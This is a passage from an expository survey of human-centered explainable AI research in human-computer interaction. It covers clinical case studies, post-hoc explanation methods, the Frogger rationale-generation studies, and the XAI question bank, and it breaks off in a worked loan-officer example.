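# Human-centered explainable AI as a research agenda in human-computer interaction

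## What human-centered explainable AI is and how it began

Explainable AI (XAI) consists of methods and designs that aim to help people understand what an AI system does and why. Human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) is an approach to XAI that starts from who needs an explanation, for what purpose and in what setting. It began to take shape in about 2019 in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Its advocates contrast it with algorithm-centered XAI, which treats explanation mainly as describing a model's internal logic or how its inputs affect its outputs.

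A study in a neurological intensive-care unit in Zurich illustrates the gap between the two. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, followed clinicians and four developers for about a year as they designed a warning system together. The system predicts whether a patient who has bled from a burst brain aneurysm will lose blood supply to part of the brain within 48 hours. The prototype's screen showed a risk score of 0.8 for one patient, with charts below it of how far each measurement had raised or lowered the score. An attending physician found the factors known at admission sensible enough, but objected to the chart of changing laboratory values: "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The physician wanted to know whether the result made clinical sense, what the staff had done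 on an earlier day when the risk was high, and whether a drug that lowers pressure in the skull would reduce the risk.

The charts show which inputs moved the score, but the physician was asking about the patient. A tidier chart of the same numbers would not have answered questions such as the one about the drug, because the model had learned correlations from the records of 143 patients. Someone could enter a lower creatinine value and see the score fall, but Bienefeld and colleagues warn that this does not show whether lowering the real patient's creatinine would make the patient safer.

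The same problem occurs in a product that hospitals already use. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed six clinicians about the Epic patient-record system's score for sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can kill within hours. The product lists the weighted factors behind each score, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew the list existed. Five of them ignored the score because they could not tell what it was for or what to do next when it was high or low. Moving the list to the front screen would help clinicians find it, but they still would not know what the score was for or how to act on it. Six people recruited through acquaintances cannot show how common this is. Still, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a systematic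 review, offers similar evidence. It included 64 studies that reported some form of explanation, but few showed how the explanation would change what a clinician does.

### The main forms of explanation

People can read a short decision tree or a simple set of rules directly, so these models need no separate explanation. For large neural networks and other opaque models, developers usually add a "post-hoc" method, which produces an explanation after the model is trained. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) surveys the common post-hoc methods.

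Feature importance lists how much each input contributed to a prediction. The Zurich charts used the best-known version, Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and treat the inputs as players sharing credit for a result. Suppose a model gives an average patient a risk of 0.5. Knowing only this patient's lactate level raises the risk to 0.7, knowing only the age raises it to 0.6, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. Lactate adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.25. Age gets 0.15 the same way, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 0.4. SHAP, a popular software method, estimates these shares for models with many inputs. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's predictions for them, and reports the linear model's weights.

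A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that most affected the output. A rule gives conditions under which the model produces the same answer, such as "lactate above this level and blood pressure below that one". An explanation by example shows similar past cases that received the same prediction. A counterfactual explanation shows what change in the input would have changed the output, so people often want one after an unwelcome decision.

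Most post-hoc methods only approximate the model, so they can leave out unusual cases or misdescribe what the model computed. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation reflects what produced the output. People can find an explanation persuasive even when it is unfaithful, and a faithful one can still be useless to them, as in Zurich.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart-care professionals three explanations of the same prediction. Most preferred SHAP for its clear graphics. Participants valued the counterfactual because it pointed toward action, but cautioned against reading it as a treatment plan, and they found the rule too superficial. The preference for SHAP does not necessarily contradict the Zurich study, where Shapley values did not impress clinicians, because the two studies asked different things.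 Haas and colleagues had people compare ready-made formats on a static prototype, while the Zurich clinicians were free to say that they wanted something else.

In the narrow sense, XAI covers only the model's workings. Liao and Varshney prefer a broad sense that also includes the training data, the system's accuracy and uncertainty, and the proper use of its output, since users ask about all of these. Their evidence includes the XAI question bank, a list of typical user questions that Liao and colleagues compiled from interviews with designers.

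### What a good explanation should do to decisions

When a person makes decisions with an AI's advice, the usual goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. In a hypothetical example, a model answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80. A clinician sees each answer and either accepts it or decides the opposite.

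| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Uses own judgment | 70 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 78 |
| Same clinician, with explanations | 78 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 80 |
| Perfectly appropriate reliance | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

The number of correct decisions is 80, minus the right answers the clinician rejects, plus the wrong ones the clinician corrects. So a human reviewer improves on the model only by correcting more errors than they introduce.

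With explanations (third row), the clinician agrees with the model in 96 cases, up from 82 without them (second row), and makes two more correct decisions. But over-reliance also rises from 12 cases to 18, and the pair does no better than the model alone. If the model's mistakes are missed emergencies, the hospital may well be worse off. Researchers who measured only trust, or only accuracy, would still call this result a success.

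Liao and Varshney add that to rely on a model appropriately, users must know how it reached its answer and be able to judge whether that reasoning is flawed. They may lack the knowledge or time to make that judgment.

### What HCI researchers objected to

Work on explanation began decades before the late 2010s. Builders of medical expert systems added explanations to them in the 1970s, and from the early 2000s HCI researchers worked on "intelligible" systems, such as sensor-driven homes and offices that could tell people what they had detected and what they were doing about it. Machine-learning researchers later developed many new explanation methods in response to deep learning, a European data protection law that many people read as containing a right to explanation, and a funding program from DARPA, the US defense research agency.

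HCI researchers objected that the people building these methods had designed them for people like themselves. *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, a 2021 workshop proposal by Ehsan, Mara and colleagues, repeats an existing criticism that the field had the "inmates running the asylum", meaning that its researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation and paid too little attention to what the intended audience needed. HCI researchers also criticized how the methods were tested. Studies with human subjects often used a substitute task, such as predicting the model's output from its explanation, which a person can do well without knowing whether to follow the output.

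The complaint can be overstated, because many of these methods help the people who build models. A list of weighted features may be exactly what an engineer needs to find a bug, and Liao and Varshney acknowledge many studies in which XAI methods improved people's understanding of a model. The problem arose when developers gave the same displays to doctors or loan applicants without checking whether they helped. Such checks are still limited. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% drew on feedback from healthcare professionals.

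### From a 2018 agenda to a workshop on agents

The first broad survey of the problem from the HCI side was *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018). They assembled 289 core papers on explanation, partly from their own knowledge and partly by keyword search, then collected 12,412 papers that cited them and mapped the citations between them. They found that work on explanation in AI and machine learning was fairly isolated from work on it in HCI, and that new research on interpretable machine learning had few links to older research on explaining expert systems. They called on HCI to take the lead in making new systems understandable. Later that year, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), from Cardiff University and IBM, argued in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that people disagreed about what "explainable"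 meant because several distinct communities of stakeholders were using the word. A stakeholder here is anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by an AI system.

The founding papers followed within three years. In 2019 Tim Miller published a survey of social science research on explanation, which both camps later cited. Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed pathologists about what they wanted to know before working with a diagnostic AI. At Georgia Tech, Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues built software that gave plain-English reasons for the moves of an AI playing the video game Frogger, and asked people to judge the reasons. IBM Research published the question bank in 2020, the same year Ehsan and Riedl proposed human-centered XAI as a research program and argued that explanation has to cover more than the model.

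Ehsan describes where that argument came from in The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*. A technology company had hired him because its security analysts would not use an AI tool for managing firewalls, the filters that control traffic into a network. The tool was accurate and explained its decisions, but managers assumed that it needed a better model or better explanations. After interviews, surveys and observation, Ehsan concluded that the analysts objected to the tool because they would take the blame if it was wrong. They wanted to see what colleagues had done with similar recommendations. He reports that use of the tool rose sharply after the team added this information. He gives no figures and is describing his own success, so his account is more useful for explaining the idea's origin than as evidence that it works.

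In 2021, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues published the idea as social transparency, which means showing users how other people used and judged an AI system's outputs. Three years earlier, Abdul and colleagues had found the same phrase in their literature search, but in an older sense that concerned people's awareness of one another's activity. They had excluded those papers as unrelated to explaining systems.

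From 2021, the community met regularly at CHI, the main annual conference in HCI. The organizers of the first workshop planned for about 30 people and a maximum of 40, but more than 100 came from over 14 countries, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, the proposal for the second workshop by Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues. The first meeting focused on who needs an explanation, why, and where. The 2022 proposal added the question of when, because a busy physician might have no use for an explanation while making a decision but want it at the end of the day. It also raised the concern that companies could use explanations to make people trust a system too much. The 2023 meeting turned to remedies. By the fourth workshop, language models had arrived, and its organizers asked in the abstract of *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2024) whether opening the black box was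 still a realistic goal. The 2025 workshop covered civic uses of AI and language models' false statements, among other subjects.

The sixth workshop, on April 13, 2026, was about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out many steps with software tools. Its organizers write in the CHI 2026 program that earlier systems gave a single output to explain, but users of an agent need to understand the chain of actions it could set off and the risks involved. They admit that their own expanded frameworks do not handle this well.

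The same few people wrote the agenda's early papers and ran its workshops, which probably explains some of its coherence. Ehsan, now at Northeastern University, helped organize the first and sixth workshops. Liao moved from IBM Research to Microsoft Research between the first and second. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, then at Princeton, joined the organizers in 2022, and Sunnie Kim and colleagues at Princeton later interviewed users of a bird-identification app about the explanations they wanted.

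Their work and the work it prompted use several methods, each with different strengths. Interviews reveal needs that designers had not thought of, like the Zurich physician's question about the drug, but cannot show that meeting those needs would improve decisions. Design scenarios let researchers try out an idea before anyone builds it, though people may not behave at work as they say they would when shown a mock-up. To find out whether an explanation causes over-reliance, researchers need a controlled experiment, in which they can fill in a table like the one above for people with and without the explanation. These experiments often use artificial tasks and participants with little at stake. Field studies include the time pressure, the liability and the twenty other alerts an hour, but so much happens at once that it is hard to isolate the explanation's effect. Literature reviews can show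 what a whole field has failed to measure, though their findings depend on what the reviewers chose to count.

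## The argument that explanation extends beyond the model

The founding argument for human-centered XAI came before most of the user studies and rests mainly on reasoning. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) present it in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, alongside a case study of their own software. They argue that an explanation is always given to somebody, so its success depends on who that person is. Most people who use consequential AI systems work in organizations, where they answer to others for what they do. A complete and accurate account of the model can therefore leave a user's "why" unanswered. They conclude that XAI needs a sociotechnical approach, which studies the technology together with the people, roles and organizations around it.

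### From the recipient to the organization

Ehsan and Riedl illustrate the first step with a self-driving car, whose engineer and passenger need different explanations. If the car brakes hard on an empty road, the engineer may want to know which sensor misfired, while the passenger may want to know whether it will happen again.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of social science research, gives this step its best support. It finds that everyday explanations have three properties that AI researchers tend to overlook. They are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Explanations are also selected, since people cite only one or two of many causes, and social,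 because the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. Miller concludes that displaying a chain of causes is not explaining, and that much XAI work does only the former.

None of this requires an explanation to extend beyond the model, though. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of spiders, beetles and other arthropods. If a user asks why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, the program need only say that the animal has eight legs instead of six. That answer suits the user and is still entirely about the program's inputs. The argument for going beyond the model therefore depends on the step about organizations.

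Ehsan and Riedl describe a scenario in which an AI recommends how much computing capacity a company should rent for an online service, and supports its recommendation with data on past usage. With too little capacity the service may crash, and with too much the company wastes money. The engineer who makes the purchase has to defend it to every team that depends on the service. Ehsan and Riedl ask whether usage data would give the engineer enough confidence to act, or whether the engineer would also need some sign of what colleagues thought, such as their votes on the recommendation.

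Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a real workplace like this, the chassis division of a German car maker, where software warned operators of coming equipment failures. Many early warnings were false, and each false one sent an operator to the machine unnecessarily. Operators pooled the warnings, ranked them, negotiated repair times and consulted specialists. Managers considered letting only a few key users adjust the system, partly because they feared that workers would change its settings to avoid maintenance work. An operator who asks "why this warning?" could be asking about a sensor threshold, or about whether the warning justifies calling somebody in at the weekend. The study drew on company documents and four interviews and did not test any explanations, so it supports the argument's step about organizations but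 not its conclusion.

In these cases, "why" can mean "why did the model recommend this?" or "why should I act on it?" An answer to the second question has to extend beyond the model, because an engineer with a perfect trace of the computation still would not know who takes the blame for a crash.

One conceivable case in which the model is fully described but the user's question remains open is enough to refute the assumption that opening the black box always suffices, without any user data. But reasoning alone cannot establish how often users are left with such a question, or whether answering it improves their decisions. Ehsan and Riedl report that in work then under way, an organization's culture strongly affected people's confidence in acting on a machine's advice, but they give no data. They also sketch an experiment in which one group would see technical explanations and another would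 also see social signals. The researchers would compare how confident each group felt about acting, but that measure alone would not detect over-reliance.

### Critical Technical Practice

Ehsan and Riedl drew on Philip Agre to explain why XAI had overlooked the second question. Agre took a doctorate in AI at MIT in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) describes how AI researchers had trouble understanding criticism because of the way they used words. "Planning" had a narrow technical meaning, roughly a data structure that works like a computer program, but researchers also applied the word to any orderly behavior. When somebody objected that people do not get through the day by executing plans, researchers thought the critic was denying that behavior had any order.

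Agre filled notebooks with detailed accounts of his own routines, such as washing the dishes, to find descriptions that did not depend on the field's vocabulary. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, then built programs that improvised instead of planning. Agre later decided that these programs repeated some of the old confusions. Both programs, for instance, showed their world from above, as if from infinitely far away. He came to think that a clean break was impossible, and that researchers should keep building things while treating technical dead ends as possible symptoms of mistaken assumptions. He called this a critical technical practice.

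Ehsan and Riedl condense the method into four steps: identify a field's core assumptions, notice what they leave out, make that central, and build technology around it. In XAI, they argue, the core assumption is that explainability is a property of the model, which leaves out the person doing the interpreting. They apply the steps to software that decides the order in which hospital radiologists read their cases. Designers would normally want its explanations to win the radiologists' acceptance. But the software can get the order wrong, and the consequences range from a late report to a neglected trauma patient. So Ehsan and Riedl suggest explanations that encourage reasonable skepticism, with a way for users to voice disagreement. They leave open how to evaluate such explanations.

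Ehsan and Riedl recommend two established HCI methods for the practical work. Participatory design gives the people who will use a system a share in decisions about it. In value-sensitive design, designers identify what the affected people care about and where their values conflict, sometimes using prompt cards. In the hospital, this would mean asking radiologists, administrators and insurers what the software should be designed to prioritize. Ehsan and Riedl admit that such work takes time, may slow publication, and needs agreement at several levels of an organization.

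Agre's idea was already familiar in HCI. Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, announced a meeting on it for the following year's CHI conference. Whether it leads to better technology is harder to judge. Ehsan and Riedl credit Agre with opening up a new line of AI research. Agre was less sure, and thought his best-known paper was popular partly because the military was interested in battlefield robots at the time. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, sees his lasting contribution as pushing technical researchers to reflect on their work, more than as any workable alternative AI. Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, finds Agre's proposal helpful but asks whether one person can be both maker and critic in a field that moves this fast. Ehsan and Riedl were trying to be both, since the system in their case study was their own.

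### Teaching a network to give reasons

In the arcade game Frogger, the player steers a frog through traffic and across a river on floating logs. Ehsan, Riedl and colleagues trained an AI agent to play the game with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The agent picks the move with the highest estimated future reward, which explains little to a lay viewer. The team therefore trained a second network to produce a "rationale", a sentence like one a human player might say after making the same move.

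For the first phase, reported in *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 players thinking aloud and collected 225 pairs of actions and reasons. From these they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any situation in the game, and trained the network on its output. On three test maps, the network's sentences matched the appropriate rule between 69% and 80% of the time. A baseline that always used the most common rule was correct at most 20% of the time.

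Then 53 raters imagined living under a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food. They watched three robots make identical moves. One gave rationales, one only announced each move, and one displayed numbers. The robot that gave rationales received the most first-place rankings. Raters liked being told why it acted, and some enjoyed its personality and playfulness, although one complained that it talked too much.

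The second phase dropped the artificial grammar. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after every move while the player explained it aloud. Software transcribed the remarks, and the players corrected the transcripts. Sixty players supplied over 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations. The team trained two versions of the network, one with only the seven-by-seven squares around the frog as input and one with the whole board. For the same step to the right, the first version generated an explanation about cars to the left and in front, while the second generated one about a more central position leaving more time to react.

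In one study, 128 raters watched videos of five moves, each with a generated rationale, a random one from the players' remarks, and one that the researchers had picked as the best human explanation. The raters scored how far each rationale made them confident in the frog, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The generated rationales clearly beat the random ones, which is a low bar, and fell short of the best human ones. Another 65 raters compared the two versions of the network directly:

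| Which version raters preferred | Nearby squares | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
| For confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
| For explaining a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| For explaining an unexpected move | 18 | 45 |

The team identified five qualities that the raters valued, based on their comments. A good rationale fitted what was happening on the screen, was clear, showed an understanding of the game's rules, sounded like something the rater might say, and showed foresight. Detail often made up for bad grammar.

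The studies support the first step of the argument, since people reacted quite differently to different explanations of the same move. They do not test the second step, because each rater watched a game alone and was accountable to no one. Ehsan and Riedl in effect concede this when they write that the work made them see the limits of studying one person with one machine. The studies also recorded only opinions. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, a 2020 paper on a similar technique, points out that the Frogger work mainly measured perceived understanding, and instead measures how well people perform a task.

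### Plausible reasons may be false

A rationale can satisfy its audience without being faithful to the agent. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that rationalizations need not reflect how the agent really decides. The network received the state of the game and the move, but not the reward estimates that led the agent to choose it, so two agents that made the same move in the same position for different reasons would get the same rationale. In the 2019 rating studies, human players made the moves shown on the screen, so there was no machine decision for the rationales to describe.

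The raters' preference for the whole-board version makes this more worrying. The agent needed only the nearby squares to play well, and Ehsan and Riedl expected the whole-board rationales to use information that the agent was not considering. Some raters preferred them for reasons that make sense only if the rationales were true. One wanted to trace the steps that led to a mistake and fix the faulty reasoning, but an engineer who tried that would be studying an invented explanation instead of the agent's actual reasoning.

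The team replies that people, too, often lack access to the causes of their own actions and instead offer a plausible reason, which listeners find useful enough. Rationales are also fast, and the team says that other methods may need to supplement them when somebody wants a deeper account. This defense is fair for a person who just wants to follow what a robot is doing, but much weaker for a person who must decide whether to overrule it. A radiologist cannot be usefully skeptical about reasons that have no connection to how the software ranked the cases. Miller points out that a designer who wants users' trust may prefer a convincing explanation to the most likely one, while the user wants to understand the decision.

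The objection does not refute the wider argument, because one can believe that users need more than an account of the model and still insist that the account be faithful. This demand has become harder to meet now that language models generate fluent explanations of their own behavior.

### How far "explanation" can stretch

If colleagues' reactions to an AI's advice count as part of its explanation, it is hard to say what would be excluded. A generous service contract, for example, might reassure a nervous analyst just as well, so it might have to count as explanation too.

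The philosopher David Lewis offered a stricter definition, on which to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Miller quotes this definition. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020), a paper on AI moderation of online communities, quotes it too, but also calls for explanations that include the community's context. The two ideas are partly compatible, because managers set thresholds and employees label training data, which makes some facts about an organization part of an output's causal history. A colleague's response to a similar recommendation last month is not part of that history unless the system learned from it. In Ehsan's firewall case, records of such responses could show analysts that following the tool was normal and defensible, but not why it had flagged a particular opening in the network. Such records are closer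 to what Miller calls justification, which gives reasons for thinking a decision good without necessarily describing how it came about.

Ehsan and Riedl could answer that the analysts needed the information, whether or not it counts as explanation. That is enough for a designer but not for a researcher, because a team that counts all useful information as explanation can report that its explanations have improved whenever use of the tool goes up, even if nobody understands the tool any better. Agre's complaint about "planning" also applies to "explanation". If the word covers anything that helps users, no finding could show that they needed something other than an explanation.

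*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) proposes judging explanations by the understanding their audience gains. A colleague's note that the tool always misjudges a server used only at the end of the year would meet this standard, because the analyst learns something about where the tool fails. A count of colleagues who clicked "accept" would mostly give the analyst an excuse if the decision turned out to be wrong.

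### Which context matters

An organization has far more context than a screen can hold, and the argument leaves open which parts to show. The engineer renting computing capacity might want colleagues' votes, a record of last year's outage, the budget, or the name of a manager who would object. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) adds that group membership affects what people find relevant, so a list that suits one team may not suit another.

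Ehsan and Riedl answer that participatory and value-sensitive design will uncover the relevant context case by case. In The Gradient, Ehsan calls the approach an ethos of design rather than a prescriptive framework. That may be good advice for a design team that has months to work, but it makes the theory hard to test, because whenever added context fails to help, a defender can say that the designers chose the wrong context. The methods also reveal conflicts without settling them. If radiologists and insurers want different things from the software, somebody still has to decide whose wishes take priority.

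Miller's point about contrast could narrow the choice of context, although Ehsan and Riedl do not use it this way. The relevant context is a change in demand if the engineer asks why the AI recommends more capacity than last quarter, but the cost of a crash if the engineer asks why it recommends more than the finance department wants. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) similarly argues that the purpose and audience of an explanation should define it. A researcher who specified these in advance could commit to a context before testing it, and the test could then show that the choice was wrong.

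### Whether everyone must mean the same thing

Two years later, the same authors took up the complaint that nobody agrees on what explainability is. *Social Construction of XAI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2022), a short workshop paper, argues that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable yet. It borrows a theory from the social study of technology, along with that theory's usual example, the bicycle. Early bicycles had no brakes because the daring young men who rode them wanted the thrill. Other groups wanted other things, and it took a long time for some designs, such as equal-sized wheels, to win out. Ehsan and Riedl argue that XAI is at a much earlier stage. Researchers who work on language often explain an answer with more text, while those who work on images use saliency maps, and forcing either group to adopt the other's meaning could stifle useful work. Ehsan and Riedl don't accept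 every definition, however. They argue that researchers should state what they mean by explainability and show how it serves the shared goal of making AI understandable to people.

This is a reasonable reply to the worry about stretching the word, since a wide definition does less harm when everyone can see that it is wide. It does not address faithfulness, because plausible reasons do not become true when a group likes them. The bicycle comparison is also imperfect, because racers and commuters can buy different bicycles, while an engineer, a nurse and a patient may all depend on one AI system whose vendor decides what they see.

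Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, use the same theory and note an old criticism of it, that it treats all groups as equals and so hides who has the power to decide. They surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups wanted transparency mainly to ensure accuracy and privacy. But while 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers thought current practice reflected their needs very well, only 28% of users did. Respondents picked their aims from a fixed list, which may have hidden differences in meaning, and transparency is a broader term than explainability. Even so, the similar aims suggest that the groups disagree less about what transparency means than Ehsan and Riedl's theory would lead one to expect. The larger problem seems to be that developers have met some groups' needs better than others'.

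## Interviews with designers and the XAI question bank

The XAI question bank is one of the best-known aids for helping product teams find out what explanations a group of users needs. It lists about 50 questions that people ask about AI systems, grouped by kind. Each one expresses a need for explanation. Designers can collect questions from users without knowing any machine learning, and engineers can then use the bank to look up which methods might answer them.

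### From methods to questions

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) describe how they built the question bank at IBM. They started with the answers that XAI methods can provide, reorganizing a published taxonomy of these methods around what a user sees. They ignored distinctions that matter only to data scientists, such as which types of model a method works on. This left four groups of methods: those that describe the whole model, those that explain one prediction, those that show how the output responds to changes in the input, and those that give examples.

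The researchers asked which user question each XAI method could answer. Four kinds of question (how, why, why not and what if) came from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who had collected the public's questions about sensor-driven systems about a decade earlier. The researchers had to add two other kinds that the methods could answer: what would have to change to get a different prediction, and what could change without altering it. They also added questions about the training data, the output and the system's performance, because they took a broad view of explainability. Four other XAI experts reviewed the mapping of methods to questions.

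The table lists the nine categories, with each question phrased as a loan officer might ask it about software that predicts whether applicants will repay. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later extended the list of methods matched to the categories, and the right-hand column combines both versions of that list.

| Category | A loan officer's question | What can answer it |
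|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the model learn from, and who is missing from it? | Documentation of the training data |
| Output | What does the score mean, and what should I do with it? | Documentation of the system's scope and proper use |
| Performance | How often is it wrong, and about whom? | Accuracy figures, a confidence level for each prediction, known limitations |
| How | What does the model look at in general? | Feature importance for the whole model, or a simple tree or set of rules that approximates it |
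| Why | Why did this applicant get a high risk score? | Feature importance for this case, a rule that the case fits, similar past applicants |
| Why not | Why isn't this applicant low-risk? | The features that separate this case from a low-risk one, typical low-risk applicants |
| What if | What would the score be for a smaller loan? | A chart or tool that shows how the prediction moves as one input changes |
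| How to be that | What would have to change for a low-risk score? | A counterfactual explanation, or a nearly identical applicant with a different result |
| How to still be this | How much could change without altering the result? | A rule or range of values that guarantees the prediction, different applicants with the same result |

The researchers started from existing methods so that any user question the bank didn't cover would point to a gap in the technology.

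### What the designers reported

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, who worked on 16 AI products between them, mostly for analysis and decision support. Each chose a product, described it and listed the questions its users would ask. The researchers showed them cards with the bank's questions only afterwards, and asked which ones users had raised or might raise. This order matters because people who see a list of categories first tend to think in those categories.

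From about 1,000 minutes of recordings, the team extracted 607 passages about explainability and 170 user questions. Of these questions, 124 fit the bank's categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 because they concerned a particular product's content, such as a request for the summary of an article. The remaining 24 led them to add five new forms of question, about how the system changes over time or how users could change it, why it uses a certain feature or piece of data, what its terms mean, and what other people have experienced with it. The last of these resembles social transparency, which Ehsan, Liao and other colleagues proposed a year later.

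Excluding 22 product-specific questions, the bank covered 84% of the questions. That is high for a list derived from algorithms, but coverage means only that a suitable category existed, and a single researcher did the coding. Several designers considered the available answers poor. One, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, described how LIME might attribute a forecast of weak sales to a garment's boot cut. She wanted to know "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" Others said that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction could not explain why the system had made an error.

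According to the designers, users usually want explanations for a practical purpose, most often to help them make a decision. A supply-chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late needs to know why, because a quick phone call may fix a small problem but not a delay caused by a storm. Users also want to judge what the system can and cannot do, correct its mistakes, and adapt to it. Doctors who know how software reads their clinic notes, for instance, may write the notes differently. Some designers also felt an ethical duty to explain. Product teams, however, mostly worried that users trusted the AI too little and hoped that explanations would get more people to use it, and a team with that aim can easily settle for explanations that only reassure users.

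Users' needs for explanations varied with their reason for wanting one, the stage of use, the type of data or algorithm, the stakes and urgency of the decision, and the user's role, attitude and knowledge. Questions about training data came up mostly when people were starting to use a system, and "why" questions after a surprising result. Liao and colleagues offer these factors as hints about where to look, without working out how they combine, and conclude that a team has to investigate its own users.

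The designers often ranked "why" questions highest but, surprisingly, repeatedly ranked performance questions lowest. They thought that lay users would struggle with accuracy figures and that small differences would not change anyone's behavior. They also ranked the counterfactual questions low and recalled only three that users had asked.

### Four steps from a question to a screen

The 2021 paper turns the question bank into a design procedure. Liao and colleagues developed the procedure with 21 practitioners at one large technology company and tried it with a team building software for a hospital. The software predicts a patient's risk of adverse events, such as an unplanned hospital stay. It uses a neural network trained mainly on Medicare claims, the billing records of the US public insurance program for older people.

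The first step is to collect questions. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, asking them to imagine using such a system and then to say what they would want to know, why, and what a good answer would look like. The interviews yielded 54 questions.

The second step is to sort the questions and set priorities. The team counted them, and four categories ranked highest. All nine participants asked why a patient was at risk. Six asked how to reduce the risk, which the team classed as "how to be that". Five asked about the training data. Four asked about performance; they wanted to know on which patients the system might work worse, and none wanted a standard accuracy figure. Counting gives more weight to people who ask many questions, who tend to be those who already understand AI. One participant with long experience of AI asked 12 questions, while another asked only three.

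People asked the same question for different reasons, so the team analyzed the reasons separately and arrived at five requirements. The system should help clinicians learn something non-obvious about the patient, choose the next step, decide whether a patient needs more of their time, and judge whether a particular prediction is reliable. It should also make clinicians more confident about using it. A "why" question could serve any of the first four requirements.

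Clinicians cared about two subjects that the IBM designers had ranked low. Medicine may differ from the designers' products, and the clinicians were imagining a future system while the designers were mostly recalling current ones. Still, this mismatch is a reason to doubt that designers can predict what their users would ask.

In the third step, designers and engineers choose a method for each priority. They chose feature importance for "why", reusing code from an earlier project instead of LIME or SHAP. For "how to be that", they chose an algorithm that finds the changes in a patient's record that would most reduce the predicted risk. They decided to answer the data questions by describing the training set's source, size, demographics and gaps.

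The performance questions were harder to answer. The engineers doubted that a general statement about the system's weak spots would be reliable or useful, so the team displayed a confidence level beside each prediction instead. This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't show where the system is weak. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction about a kind of patient who was rare in its data, which was the clinicians' worry.

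The fourth step is to design, check the result against the requirements, and revise. The first screen listed changes that would lower a patient's predicted risk, but it included past emergency visits, which no doctor can undo, and mood disorders. Designers recalled that one participant had asked for plausible and affordable actions and had said, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." The engineers then barred the algorithm from suggesting changes to unchangeable features, and medical experts helped link the remaining features to resources. The revised screen linked "pneumonia risk" to information about the vaccine and a way to order it, and "smoking" to programs for quitting.

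The revision also made the screen safer, though the paper presents it as a way to make the advice actionable. As with creatinine in Zurich, a change that lowers the score may not help the patient. Medical guidelines justify the vaccine, and the algorithm only brings it to the doctor's attention.

The team showed its prototypes to the same nine clinicians and made further changes, but the paper omits the final system and the last round of user research because they were proprietary. The paper therefore shows that the procedure produced a more sensible screen, but not whether it led to better care. A team can also follow this user-centered procedure without meeting a user, because Liao and colleagues suggest that teams with little access to users go through the question bank themselves and mark the questions that seem to apply.

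### A worked example: the loan officer's tool

Suppose a bank's software estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting, and the bank refuses anyone above 15%. One applicant asks to borrow $12,000 over three years, and the estimate is 22%.

A designer asks a loan officer what she would want to know, and she says, "Why is it so high?" When the designer asks what she would do with the answer, she says that while the applicant is still at her desk, she would like to offer a smaller loan that the bank could accept. Her question is worded as a "why" question, but it belongs under "how to be that" in the question bank.

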